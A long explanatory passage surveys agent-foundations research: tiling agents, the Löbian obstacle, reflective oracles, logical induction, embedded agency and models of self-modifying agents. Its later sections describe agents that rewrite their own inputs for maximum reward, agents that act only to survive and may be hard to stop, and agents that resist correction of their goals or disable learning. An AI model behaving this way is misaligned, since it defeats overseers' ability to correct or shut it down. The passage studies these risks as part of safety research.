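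In one proposal, an AI predicts the video that cameras would record if it carried out a plan, people rate the video, and the AI picks the plan with the best rating. Christiano describes how this could fail if the best-rated plan tampers with the cameras. He next considers giving the raters AI assistants, but assistants do not help if they cannot find out what is happening off camera.

A third proposal was to search for a model of the world that predicts the videos and that people can understand. As an objection, Christiano imagined an AI that simulates every atom, including those of the computer that stores the videos. It could predict the videos by reading them off the simulated computer, without using any concept people would recognise. But this assumed an agent larger than its world, which is impossible because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer.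 Christiano dropped the assumption and found that a weaker version of the objection still held, since a model could leave out most of the atoms and still use concepts that mean nothing to people.

A failure in a simple case can refute a method that is supposed to work everywhere, but success in simple cases is little evidence that the method will work in complicated ones. Even a failure counts only if the method has to handle that case. Christiano asked for failure stories to be plausible and admitted that this standard is vague. A computer scientist who claims that an algorithm is slow on some network can specify every point and link in it, but nobody can specify a whole world that way.

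Many people told Christiano that real neural networks do nothing as simple as deducing conclusions from axioms. He replied that he had never seen a safety method that worked because a system was complicated, so a method that fails for simple reasoning would probably fail for complicated reasoning too. However, demanding a method that always works may lead a researcher to reject one that would have worked on every system anyone was going to build. Christiano thought there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could describe a plausible way it could fail. He also thought it about as likely as not that theory would produce no major insight, so he wanted experiments to go ahead at the same time.

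### How a simplification can go wrong

Researchers who favour unbounded analysis recognise three common mistakes. One is to simplify away what made the problem confusing, as in models where the parent agent simulates its successor. One warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. The remedy is to state exactly what the simplification removed and make it a requirement for any solution, which is how the Vingean principle entered the tiling problem.

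A second mistake is to hide the difficulty in a term that nobody has defined. Suppose a philosopher announces that the ideal chess program calculates the ideal goodness, g, of every move and plays the move with the highest g. This looks exact until a programmer tries to write the part that calculates g. The same thing can happen with agents. AIXI, for example, has no way to represent an action that drops an anvil on its own computer. A theorist might try to repair this with a formula such as:

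value of an action = expected reward through the sensors + D

Here D is the expected gain or loss from everything the action does to the agent itself. Calculating D is the whole problem, and the formula gives no method for doing it. Theorists can catch this mistake by asking whether they could write the complete program for an unlimited computer.

The third danger is that nobody can run an imaginary program, so a conceptual error in it may last until a reader happens to spot it. In a working program, such an error often becomes obvious when the program does something absurd. For example, the simplest version of the endless sequence of theories in the 2013 paper looks reasonable but is inconsistent. Steinhardt thought that MIRI's researchers commonly failed to check their ideas against concrete examples.

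Some toy cases can be run as programs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2014 program by Mihaly Barasz and colleagues in which agents read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents decide by looking for proofs about what their opponent will do. Some cooperate reliably without letting others exploit them, and the proof that they cooperate relies on Löb's theorem, which is a help here instead of an obstacle. Running such a program can expose mistakes in the logic, but it can't show whether real agents resemble the ones in the program.

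### From success in a toy case to success in practice

The most ambitious use of a toy case is to infer that what works there will work in reality. Philosophers of science have studied when this inference is reasonable. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg distinguishes two easily confused motives for simplifying. In Galilean idealization, scientists distort a system because they cannot yet do the full calculation, and they intend to remove the distortions later. In minimalist idealization, they include only the few causes that matter most and do not plan to add the rest. In Weisberg's third kind, they use several incompatible models of the same thing, each good for a different purpose.

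Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) explains how removing a distortion can provide evidence for a model. One of his examples is Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr first treated the nucleus as too heavy to move. On this assumption, certain spectral lines of helium should have exactly four times the frequency of the matching hydrogen lines, but the measured ratio was about 4.0016. When Bohr allowed the nucleus to move slightly, his model gave 4.0016 as well. The correction counted in the model's favour because it came from giving the nucleus a finite mass, as real nuclei have, and was not invented to fit the measurement.

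The tiling results have nothing like this. Nobody can start with a theorem about agents that reason by proof, add a small term for uncertainty, and calculate how well an uncertain agent would do. Relaxing each assumption requires proving a new theorem, and the proposed theorem may be false.

Researchers who experiment on neural networks have a similar problem. In a February 2026 blog post, *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Liu describes the common criticism that what works in a toy model may fail in a real one, or may work there for an entirely different reason. Liu recommends building a series of intermediate cases between the two, changing one feature at a time. If the behaviour changes at some step, the researcher knows which feature to study.

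One of Liu's students was investigating an odd effect in a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, trained on a standard collection of small photographs. The student reproduced the effect with a tiny network and points on a plane, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. Liu suggested an intermediate case that kept the large network but used only ten photographs, one for each type of object in the collection. The student had treated simplicity as a single choice, but the network and the data could be simplified separately.

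A theorist can follow the same advice by relaxing one assumption at a time. This is straightforward for assumptions that come in degrees, such as the amount of computing power or the reliability of a sensor. It is harder to define a case halfway between an agent outside its world and one inside it. One attempt is the model Everitt and colleagues use, in which the agent can rewrite itself but nothing else can modify it.

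### From failure in a toy case to failure in practice

The ideal conditions of a toy case may themselves cause a method to fail, so a failure there doesn't show that the method would do no better under worse conditions. This weakens the case for treating failures in toy cases as more informative than successes. Liu gives Ernst Ising's model of magnetism as an example of a good toy model. It includes only the influence of neighbouring atoms on each other, yet it reproduces the temperature at which a magnet suddenly loses its magnetism.

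The history of the model is less encouraging. In 1925 Ising solved it for atoms in a single line, found no such temperature, and wrongly concluded that there would be none in three dimensions either. Rudolf Peierls argued in 1936 that two dimensions are enough for one to exist. A single disturbance in a line cuts off the atoms on one side from those on the other, but in a sheet their influence can go around it.

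The Löbian obstacle could be an artifact of formal logic, just as the lack of a phase transition in Ising's model of a magnet was an artifact of placing the magnet's parts on a line. Soares and Fallenstein considered this possibility and replied that many of the same obstacles also appear in early systems that assign probabilities to logical statements. However, Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although Armstrong did not prove that such agents tile. Both observations can be correct, because a probabilistic system that insists on exact knowledge of its own probabilities can run into a similar paradox but may avoid it by accepting a small error.

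Finding the same obstacle in several systems might still seem to be evidence that it is general. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this kind of check in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Since every model of a population is false in some way, he suggested studying the same question with several models that simplify differently, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If the models all give the same answer, it probably does not depend on any one simplification.

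Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between false models may reflect only what the models have in common. If one of the models were known to be true, a result they all agreed on would have to be true, but usually none is known to be. Levins replied in the same journal issue that he had never meant agreement to replace observation, and that scientists also choose the shared assumptions and test them against the world.

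Orzack and Sober's objection applies strongly to the Löbian obstacle. The systems known to have it, in arithmetic and in the logic of belief, share self-reference and similar rules of reasoning, so they would all have it whether or not real agents do. Levins's answer helps less here than it did in biology, where researchers could observe populations. Nobody has yet built an agent that uses proofs to decide how to rewrite itself and watched it get stuck.

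### From a toy case to a clearer question

The most modest claim for a toy case is that it turns a vague worry into a definite question. *Understanding (with) Toy Models*, by Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann (2018), helps to explain the value of this by distinguishing toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that do not. A model of the Sun with a single planet belongs to Newton's theory of gravity, which astronomers can also use to calculate how much difference the missing planets make. Such a model can explain how something actually happens.

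Thomas Schelling's model of segregation has no such theory behind it. Two kinds of counter sit on a chequerboard, and each moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours soon produces sharp segregation. The model shows how segregation could arise without strong prejudice, but not that any particular city became segregated this way.

The tiling agents are more like Schelling's counters than the planet. The mathematics behind them is secure, but it is not a tested theory of how artificial agents behave. The models can therefore show that an agent could fail to trust its successor for a purely logical reason, but not whether one ever will. Yudkowsky thought it quite possible that this obstacle was an artefact of the logical setting, and took that as a challenge to show how probabilistic reasoning removes it. That task is much more definite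 than "make self-improvement safe", and Demski and colleagues were working on a version of it 12 years later.

But a clear question can still be useless, and this is hard to judge while the work is going on, as MIRI and its largest funder found in 2016.

### An outside review of MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, arranged an unusually thorough review of MIRI's research while considering whether to give it a grant. MIRI chose five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers and eight academics wrote reviews, and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours studying the research programme. Four of the results were about assigning probabilities to logical statements that are too hard to prove in the time available, and the fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. The 2013 tiling paper was not among them, so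 the verdict applies to it only indirectly.

Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on making a proof-checking program reason about its own proofs. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Most of its advisers did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe, though some thought it could help. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

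Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the programme's relevance "particularly tentative", because few people were qualified to assess the work. It noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, was also the most optimistic. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000.

MIRI (2016) accepted many of the criticisms as reasonable but disagreed about the importance of two of the papers, because they had led directly to a stronger result. This was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. If reviewers could not foresee this, MIRI suggested, either the papers were badly explained or their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone. This is a fair defence of the papers as steps in a line of research, but it does not answer the doubt about relevance,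 because a toy result can lead to a better toy result without either applying to a real agent. Open Philanthropy (2017) later renewed and increased its support, granting $3.75 million over three years.

Dewey set out his doubts in 2017. He agreed that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that designers should understand what they were building, but he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. He also thought it might be impossible to connect such axioms usefully to neural networks. For example, a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, might in theory count as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but that description might be no help to an engineer trying to work out how the network could fail. He put the chance that mature work of this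 kind would significantly help people build safe AI at about 10%, allowing for other research that might make it unnecessary, and considered that high enough to justify some funding.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, answered that AIXI was a poor test because it mainly combined ideas the field already used. He pointed instead to Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose basic theory engineers do rely on. He also thought that small early choices could be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes as a result.

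These examples show that basic theory can be very useful, but Soares chose them knowing how they had turned out. Dewey's evidence is also limited, because few people had tried to apply complete axioms to real systems. The advisers' warning about deep learning has become more relevant, because most self-improving agents now in use are built around large neural networks.

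## Relaxing the assumptions: sensors, probability and self-reference, 2013 to 2018

The basic tiling proofs apply to an agent that knows every fact about its world and requires certainty. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff began to relax both conditions in the same 2013 paper, and researchers at MIRI continued the work over the next five years.

### A successor that sees more than its parent

Suppose the parent in the register world knows that the two numbers must add up to 8, but not what they must multiply to. A card in another room shows the required product, which is either 12 or 15. The parent can't see the card, so it considers building a successor with a camera. The successor should write 2 and 6 if the card shows 12, and 3 and 5 if it shows 15.

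T, the theory that the parent and successor share, cannot prove by itself that either pair of numbers is OK, so the successor's proof also uses an observation. The original argument's first step, that a successor acts only if T proves the action is OK, therefore fails here. The successor adds the observation to T as an axiom, so the parent has to approve a reasoner whose theory is stronger than its own before it knows what that axiom will be.

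With only two possible cards, the parent can get around this. Anything that follows from T and the observation "the card shows 12" also follows from T alone in the form "if the card shows 12, then …". The parent can prove one such statement for each card, but that means doing the successor's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle forbids. It also could not do this for a camera with millions of possible pictures. It needs the general claim that whatever the successor proves from a true observation is true in the actual world, whichever possible world that is.

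To state this claim, the parent needs a definition of truth that covers all the successor's statements in every possible world. The logician Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language. But a stronger set theory can define truth for a weaker one by describing a structure in which all the weaker theory's axioms hold.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair lets the successor learn new facts, but each ancestor needs a stronger set theory than its descendants. A chain of a hundred successors therefore has to start a hundred levels up and get weaker at every step, like the finite list from T₁₀ down to T₀. The world is still deterministic, although the agent no longer knows all of it.

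### Expected utility and the choice of a rule

Real sensors make mistakes, so an agent also needs probabilities. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their model to expected utility, but called the extension "very crude". Their agent could be unsure which world it was in, but it still relied on proofs to decide what to do, so the reasoning behind Löb's theorem still applied.

They also had no satisfactory rule for choosing between actions. In the original model, an action is either OK or not, whereas expected utility comes in degrees. Each obvious rule has a drawback when the action is to build a successor. An agent that accepts anything above a fixed score may approve a successor much worse than itself. An agent that insists on the best action has to show that no other successor would do better, which is hard without predicting what they would all do. An agent can instead accept any improvement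 on its present plan, as the Gödel machine does, but the outcome depends on which improvements it happens to find. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left the choice of a fundamental rule as an open problem.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Armstrong's April 2013 observation about probabilistic agents built on a new probabilistic logic by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz. This logic assigns a probability to every statement, including statements about its own probabilities. Exact self-knowledge would lead to a paradox. For example, the statement "this statement has a probability below 30%" is false if the system gives it 30%, and true if the system gives it 29%. A system that knew its own probabilities exactly would then know whether the statement was true, and should have given it 0% or 100%. Christiano solved this by letting the system know its own probabilities only to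 within a small error. It can be sure that the probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it cannot tell which side of 30% the probability is on.

This small error blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. The original proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". In the probabilistic version, L could be equivalent to "if L has a probability of at least 90%, then P". The original proof also needs axiom 4, under which a theory that proves a statement can also prove that the statement is provable. The probabilistic system has only an approximate form of this axiom. If a statement has a probability of at least 91%, the system can be nearly certain that the probability is at least 90%, but not that it is at least 91%.

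Following the old proof with these changes leads to "if L has a probability of at least 91%, then P". The next step in the old proof was to conclude L, but that now requires the same statement with 90% in place of 91%. The proof stops there because nothing has ruled out a probability between 90% and 91%. Making the error smaller would narrow that range but not eliminate it.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample, which showed that no other proof could work. The system can disprove 0 = 1, so it can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability of at most 1%. It can therefore disprove "0 = 1 has a probability of at least 90%". Because a false statement implies anything, it can also prove "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1". If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would then have to prove 0 = 1, which it doesn't.

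An agent of this kind can trust an identical successor to within a small error without weakening its axioms. But Christiano and colleagues had proved only that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, and nobody had a program that could calculate it. The announcement *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* cautioned that resolving the Löbian obstacle would require a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. Demski and colleagues took up the missing tiling theorem only in 2025.

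### Agents that can model their equals

AIXI cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI, and ordinary programs with unlimited time have a similar problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second if they differ. Suppose the players are deterministic programs with each other's source code. If each could predict the other perfectly, both would always win, which is impossible. If each tries to simulate the other, neither simulation ever finishes.

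In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The answer is yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers avoid the paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so either answer counts as correct. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can be consistent in this way for all such machines.

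An agent uses the oracle to compare two actions, 0 and 1, by asking about a biased coin. The coin comes up 1 with this probability:

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

Here u₀ and u₁ are the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The probability is then (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0.

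In Matching Pennies, let heads be action 1, and suppose the second player chooses heads with probability q. The first player's coin then comes up 1 with probability q, so the first player chooses heads if q is above ½ and tails if it is below. The second player does the reverse, choosing whichever side the first player is less likely to choose. Both rules can hold only if each player chooses heads exactly half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle produces it.

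These agents still have more computing power than any real agent, but they are only partly separate from their environment, because the other players are now ordinary parts of it. Fallenstein and colleagues hoped such a model would help show which features of real agents come from limited reasoning and which come from being part of the world.

This approach requires a kind of computation that nobody has. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for people to work on tiling, Demski describes it as a sort of "prophecy", because it lets a program look ahead to the output of any program, including itself. A parent with this power could foresee everything its successor will do, so tiling results for such agents would not show how to trust a successor without predicting its actions.

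Some reflective oracles are closer to real computers than others. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can generally tell when it has. All the players must also use the same oracle, a requirement the paper describes as hard to justify. This matters because many games have more than one equilibrium. If two drivers meet on a road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right. A shared oracle picks one equilibrium for both drivers, but with separate oracles they might follow different ones and crash.

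### Procrastination without proofs

Agents with a reflective oracle can trust an endless line of successors, which seems to solve the tiling problem, but they are still subject to the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a task to the next. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless row of agents, each of which must press a button if there is any chance that no later agent will, and otherwise may press it or not.

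Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses the button is less than 1. Then the probability that agent 6 or a later agent presses it is also less than 1, so agent 5 must press it, which contradicts the supposition. By the same argument, the oracle must assign probability 1, at every point in the row, to someone pressing the button from then on. But this is consistent with nobody ever pressing it, because each agent relies on the oracle's answer about the agents after it.

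Christiano's probabilistic logic has the same flaw, so the problem extends beyond agents that use proofs, as Fallenstein and Soares had expected. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises their argument that the procrastination paradox and the Löbian obstacle matter beyond the logical model they had studied.

The paradox may still be an artefact of infinite time. One reader pointed out that it can't occur if the row of agents ends, because the last agent has nobody to rely on and has to press the button. The reply was that a person can immediately see what to do even in the infinite case, so a theory that gives the wrong answer is missing something about good reasoning. That argument is a reason to distrust the theory, but it is weak evidence that a real agent would procrastinate this way.

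### Being unsure about mathematics

Ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. By the laws of probability, a perfectly consistent reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated it.

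Logical induction, which MIRI researchers introduced in *Logical Induction* (2016), drops this assumption. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain it as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the program sets a price for each share, and that price is its probability for the statement, so 50 cents means 50%. Meanwhile, an ordinary theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

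Traders are programs that buy and sell at these prices. The program that sets the prices is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is reasonably fast if the time needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable program can meet this condition.

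Many other properties follow from this one. For example, if the price of a share kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever, so the price has to settle down. The table shows how prices behave for some sequences of statements, where the nth statement gets its price on day n.

| Sequence of statements | Price on day n, as n grows |
|---|---|
| True theorems that a fast program lists, even if their proofs are extremely long | Approaches 100% |
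| "The nth digit of π is a 7", if there is no fast way to guess the digits | Approaches 10% |
| "The nth program stops within a billion steps", for a fast list of programs that never stop | Approaches 0% |
| "Today's price for this statement is below 50%" | Approaches 50% |

The last row shows the same kind of paradox that arose in Christiano's logic, and the inductor handles it similarly. The probability it assigns comes so close to 50% that the inductor can't predict which side the probability will fall on.

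MIRI did not expect practical AI to work by formal logic. In a 2016 comment for Open Philanthropy, one of its researchers wrote that advanced systems would almost certainly not be logic-based. The researcher argued that any general AI will face questions it cannot fully work out, and that a theory of good reasoning in this situation would make such systems easier to understand.

### What a logical inductor can trust

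Ideally, a proof-based agent would believe that whatever it proves is true. A probabilistic reasoner would similarly trust its own later probabilities. If it learned that it would later give some statement φ a probability above 90%, it should now give φ a probability of at least 90%.

Even this can fail. Let φ be "on that later day, I will give this statement a probability below 90%". If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be above 90%, it can conclude that φ is false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by blurring the threshold. They replace the exact condition "the later probability is above p" with a weight, w. The weight is 0 if the later probability is p or less, rises steadily above p, and reaches 1 at p + δ, where δ is a small margin. If p is 90% and δ is 2 percentage points, a later probability of 91% gives a weight of ½. They then proved this:

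Eₙ(φ × w) ≳ p × Eₙ(w)

Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. So in the cases where the inductor expects to be at least 90% confident later, it expects to be right at least about 90% of the time. For the paradoxical statement, the later probability is so close to 90% that the weight is almost 0 and the two sides are nearly equal.

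The later day can be far in the future, so an inductor on day 100 can trust its opinions on day 2¹⁰⁰ even though it cannot yet work out what they will be. Inductors therefore meet the Vingean principle, unlike agents with a reflective oracle. This self-trust is also stronger than another property that Garrabrant and colleagues proved, that an inductor does not expect its opinions to shift in any particular direction. A reasoner could have that weaker property and still expect its later opinions to be wrong. If it gives φ a probability of 50%, and expects to become certain of φ when φ is false and certain of not-φ when φ is true, its average expected opinion is still 50%.

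The guarantee applies only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues had no good bound on how long the errors take to shrink, so the theorem does not show that an inductor is reliable on any particular day. This matters for an agent that rewrites itself, because a single bad rewrite may be permanent. The guarantee also concerns a later reasoner that is the same program with more time and more proofs, whereas a successor may have a different design.

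Logical induction assigns probabilities but does not choose actions, or even what to think about. It also uses computing power inefficiently. Proving that an agent's beliefs are trustworthy is only part of proving that the agent will keep its goals. Demski mentions a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction.

### Whether the obstacle was an artefact of logic

A computable reasoner that does not demand proof can trust its later beliefs without weakening its theory at each step. Demski told a reader of *Seeking Collaborators* that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* questions whether the obstacle was ever a real problem. One reader objected that its proposed escape only produces a new system that trusts the old one but still does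 not trust itself.

Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent that isn't trying to trust a successor. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about the results of each choice. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of the following statement, and otherwise takes the $10:

S: If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

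Suppose S is provable. The agent will then find the proof, take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this implication, so S is provable by Löb's theorem. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

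Making the agent less certain often does not help. If it is 95% sure that it faces this choice, the same reasoning can still mislead it about what would happen if it does. The agent can also be uncertain for an unhelpful reason. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps turning left. Making the agent occasionally try each action at random lets it learn the real results, but only if it faces similar choices many times. Logical induction does not clearly solve this problem either, since Garrabrant and colleagues were unsure whether a logical inductor has sensible beliefs about what would follow from something impossible.

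The obstacle to trusting a successor therefore came largely from requiring proof, as Yudkowsky had suspected it might. But the self-reference behind the obstacle also causes problems when an agent chooses actions, and adding probabilities does not remove those problems.

### Putting the agent inside its world

All these results are theorems about imaginary agents. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein tried to provide a concrete world for such agents with Botworld, which MIRI's *New Report* describes as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents. Botworld is a grid that follows fixed rules, like Conway's Game of Life, and contains robots that run programs on simple simulated computers. These computers are part of the grid, so events in the world can interfere with a robot's computations.

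*Exploring Botworld*, a follow-up post, explains that the aim was to compare theories of AI by giving complex agents simple games to play. One reader doubted this would be possible, because the simulated computers were too limited for automated theorem proving or complicated planning. The robots could run the simple language they came with, but an agent that searches for proofs about its successor would need far more computing power. Botworld made the agent part of its world, but most of the agents that theorists wanted to study were still too demanding to run there.

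Demski and Garrabrant brought these difficulties together in *Embedded Agency*, first published in 2018. They described four features of an agent inside its world and used them to divide the subject into four areas of research, but warned that the features are closely connected.

| Feature of the agent | Area of research | Example of an unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| It has no clear input and output channels | Decision theory | Judging an action that the agent can prove it will not take |
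| It is smaller than its world | Models of the world | Keeping a goal when a new theory of the world has no place for the terms that define it |
| It can reason about itself and improve itself | Robust delegation | Trusting a successor that is much more intelligent |
| It consists of parts | Subsystem alignment | Searching for solutions without creating a part that has its own goals |

Logical induction belongs mainly to the second area, since it provides a way to be uncertain about facts that are too hard to work out. Tiling belongs to the third. Demski and Garrabrant write that the parent has all the power in one sense, because it decides what to build, but that the successor has it in another, because it is much more intelligent. The parent may also have inconsistent goals, which the successor has to work out. The 2013 tiling models avoid this difficulty by giving both agents the same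 exactly defined goal.

The fourth area is the furthest from these toy cases. An agent with the goal of saving the world might start a smaller program whose only goal is to make money. That program could recommend plans that look profitable but do great harm, because they bring in more money. The same thing could happen by accident if a broad search for solutions turns up a program with its own goal. The 2013 models treat the agent as a single unit with one goal, so a proof that the agent can trust its successor does not cover conflicts within the agent.

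## From perfect to imperfect decision-makers, 2016 to 2020

Moving from proofs to probabilities altered so much of the tiling problem that it is hard to tell which change had which effect. Another line of work on self-modification allows a cleaner comparison. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfect decision-maker of the right design will never harm its original goal by rewriting itself. In 2020 other researchers let the agent in the same model make small errors and found that the guarantee fails for one kind of error.

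### Offers an agent might accept

Both papers build on work from 2011. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) gave an agent modelled on AIXI the ability to change its own code, then offered it what they called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent gets more reward than it could earn in any other way, but it has to turn itself into a program that can only repeat one default action. An agent that maximises reward should accept a genuine offer. If it has misjudged the offer, it gets very little reward and can no longer do anything about it.

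In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau added a "delusion box", which lets the agent rewrite its own inputs. A reward-seeking agent will use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code as well. In the simple case they analysed, an agent that already has the maximum reward can lose it only by losing its code, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole goal is to survive. They gave arguments for these results rather than full proofs.

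In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proved that an agent will keep its utility function if nothing outside can read or change its program and it switches to a new program only for a strict improvement. The agent already takes the best actions according to its present utility function, so no other program can score higher by that standard. The result depends largely on the strict improvement rule, because an agent that sometimes switched when two programs tied could still change itself. Everitt and colleagues noticed that the result holds even for an agent that doesn't understand what self-modification does.

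### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues also used a second model, in which each action specifies the agent's next utility function instead of its next policy. The agent then follows the best policy for that function. This model can produce the same changes in behaviour as the first, although it looks narrower. For any policy, there is a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action follows the policy and 0 otherwise, so an agent can adopt the policy by adopting that function.

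Actions name policies instead of containing them. If actions contained policies, each policy would be a rule for choosing among policies, and there are always more such rules than policies to choose from. Some policies therefore have no name, but Everitt and colleagues proved that a designer can always add a name for a best one.

Whether an agent changes its goal depends on how it calculates the value of doing so. The chess program described earlier can replace its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose it earns an average of 0.6 per step by playing well, but after the change would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 by the original standard. If γ is 0.9, the discounted total of a steady score is ten times the score per step, so the highest possible total is 10.

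| Agent | How it values the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at each later step | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that its present policy stays in charge | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, knowing that the new policy will take over | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

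The realistic agent's 1.5 is made up of 0.6 for the present step and a total of 0.9 for the careless steps that follow. After the change, any move gives the hedonistic agent a perfect score. At worst, its only remaining goal is to stay switched on and keep getting that score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no incentive to change its goal or to avoid changing it, so it may damage itself by accident.

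A difference like the one between the last two agents appears in ordinary learning programs. In one test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent on its way to some gold can stop to drink whisky, which brings a small reward but makes most of its later moves random. Q-learning estimates what the best policy would earn if the agent could follow it, so it values drinking as if a drunk agent would still walk straight to the gold. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from what the agent actually does, including its random moves, so its estimates reflect the poor results of drinking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same test for agents built on language models.

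### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

The main theorem of 2016 is about a realistic agent whose original policy, π₁, is optimal. Let πₜ be the policy it has turned itself into by step t, and let h be any history that its own actions lead to. Then:

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Q₁ is the expected total utility from that point on, measured by the original utility function. The agent's next action has as high a Q₁ as the action its first policy would have chosen, no matter how many times the agent has rewritten itself.

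The proof goes one step at a time. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy at step t is also optimal, and that it could name a successor that acts badly after just one possible percept. If that percept has a probability of 1% and the bad actions would then lose 5 units of utility, naming this successor instead of the original policy reduces expected utility by 0.9 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.045 units. An optimal policy avoids any unnecessary loss, however small, so it does not name the flawed successor. The policy at step t + 1 is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

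The argument requires every percept to have some chance of occurring, since a flaw that could never matter would not reduce the agent's utility. It also requires that neither the agent's utility nor the environment's responses depend on the rewrites themselves. Everitt and colleagues describe the optimal policies as "essentially non-modifying". The agent may still adopt a faster program that behaves the same way, or one that would act badly only in situations its own actions never lead to. Unlike Hibbard's result, the theorem covers every optimal policy, no matter how the agent breaks ties.

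A goal that an agent preserves can still be wrong. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the realistic agent will resist attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers its expected utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the 2016 result as a proof of safety for agents that judge the future by their current utility function, but these agents are safe only by the standard of that function.

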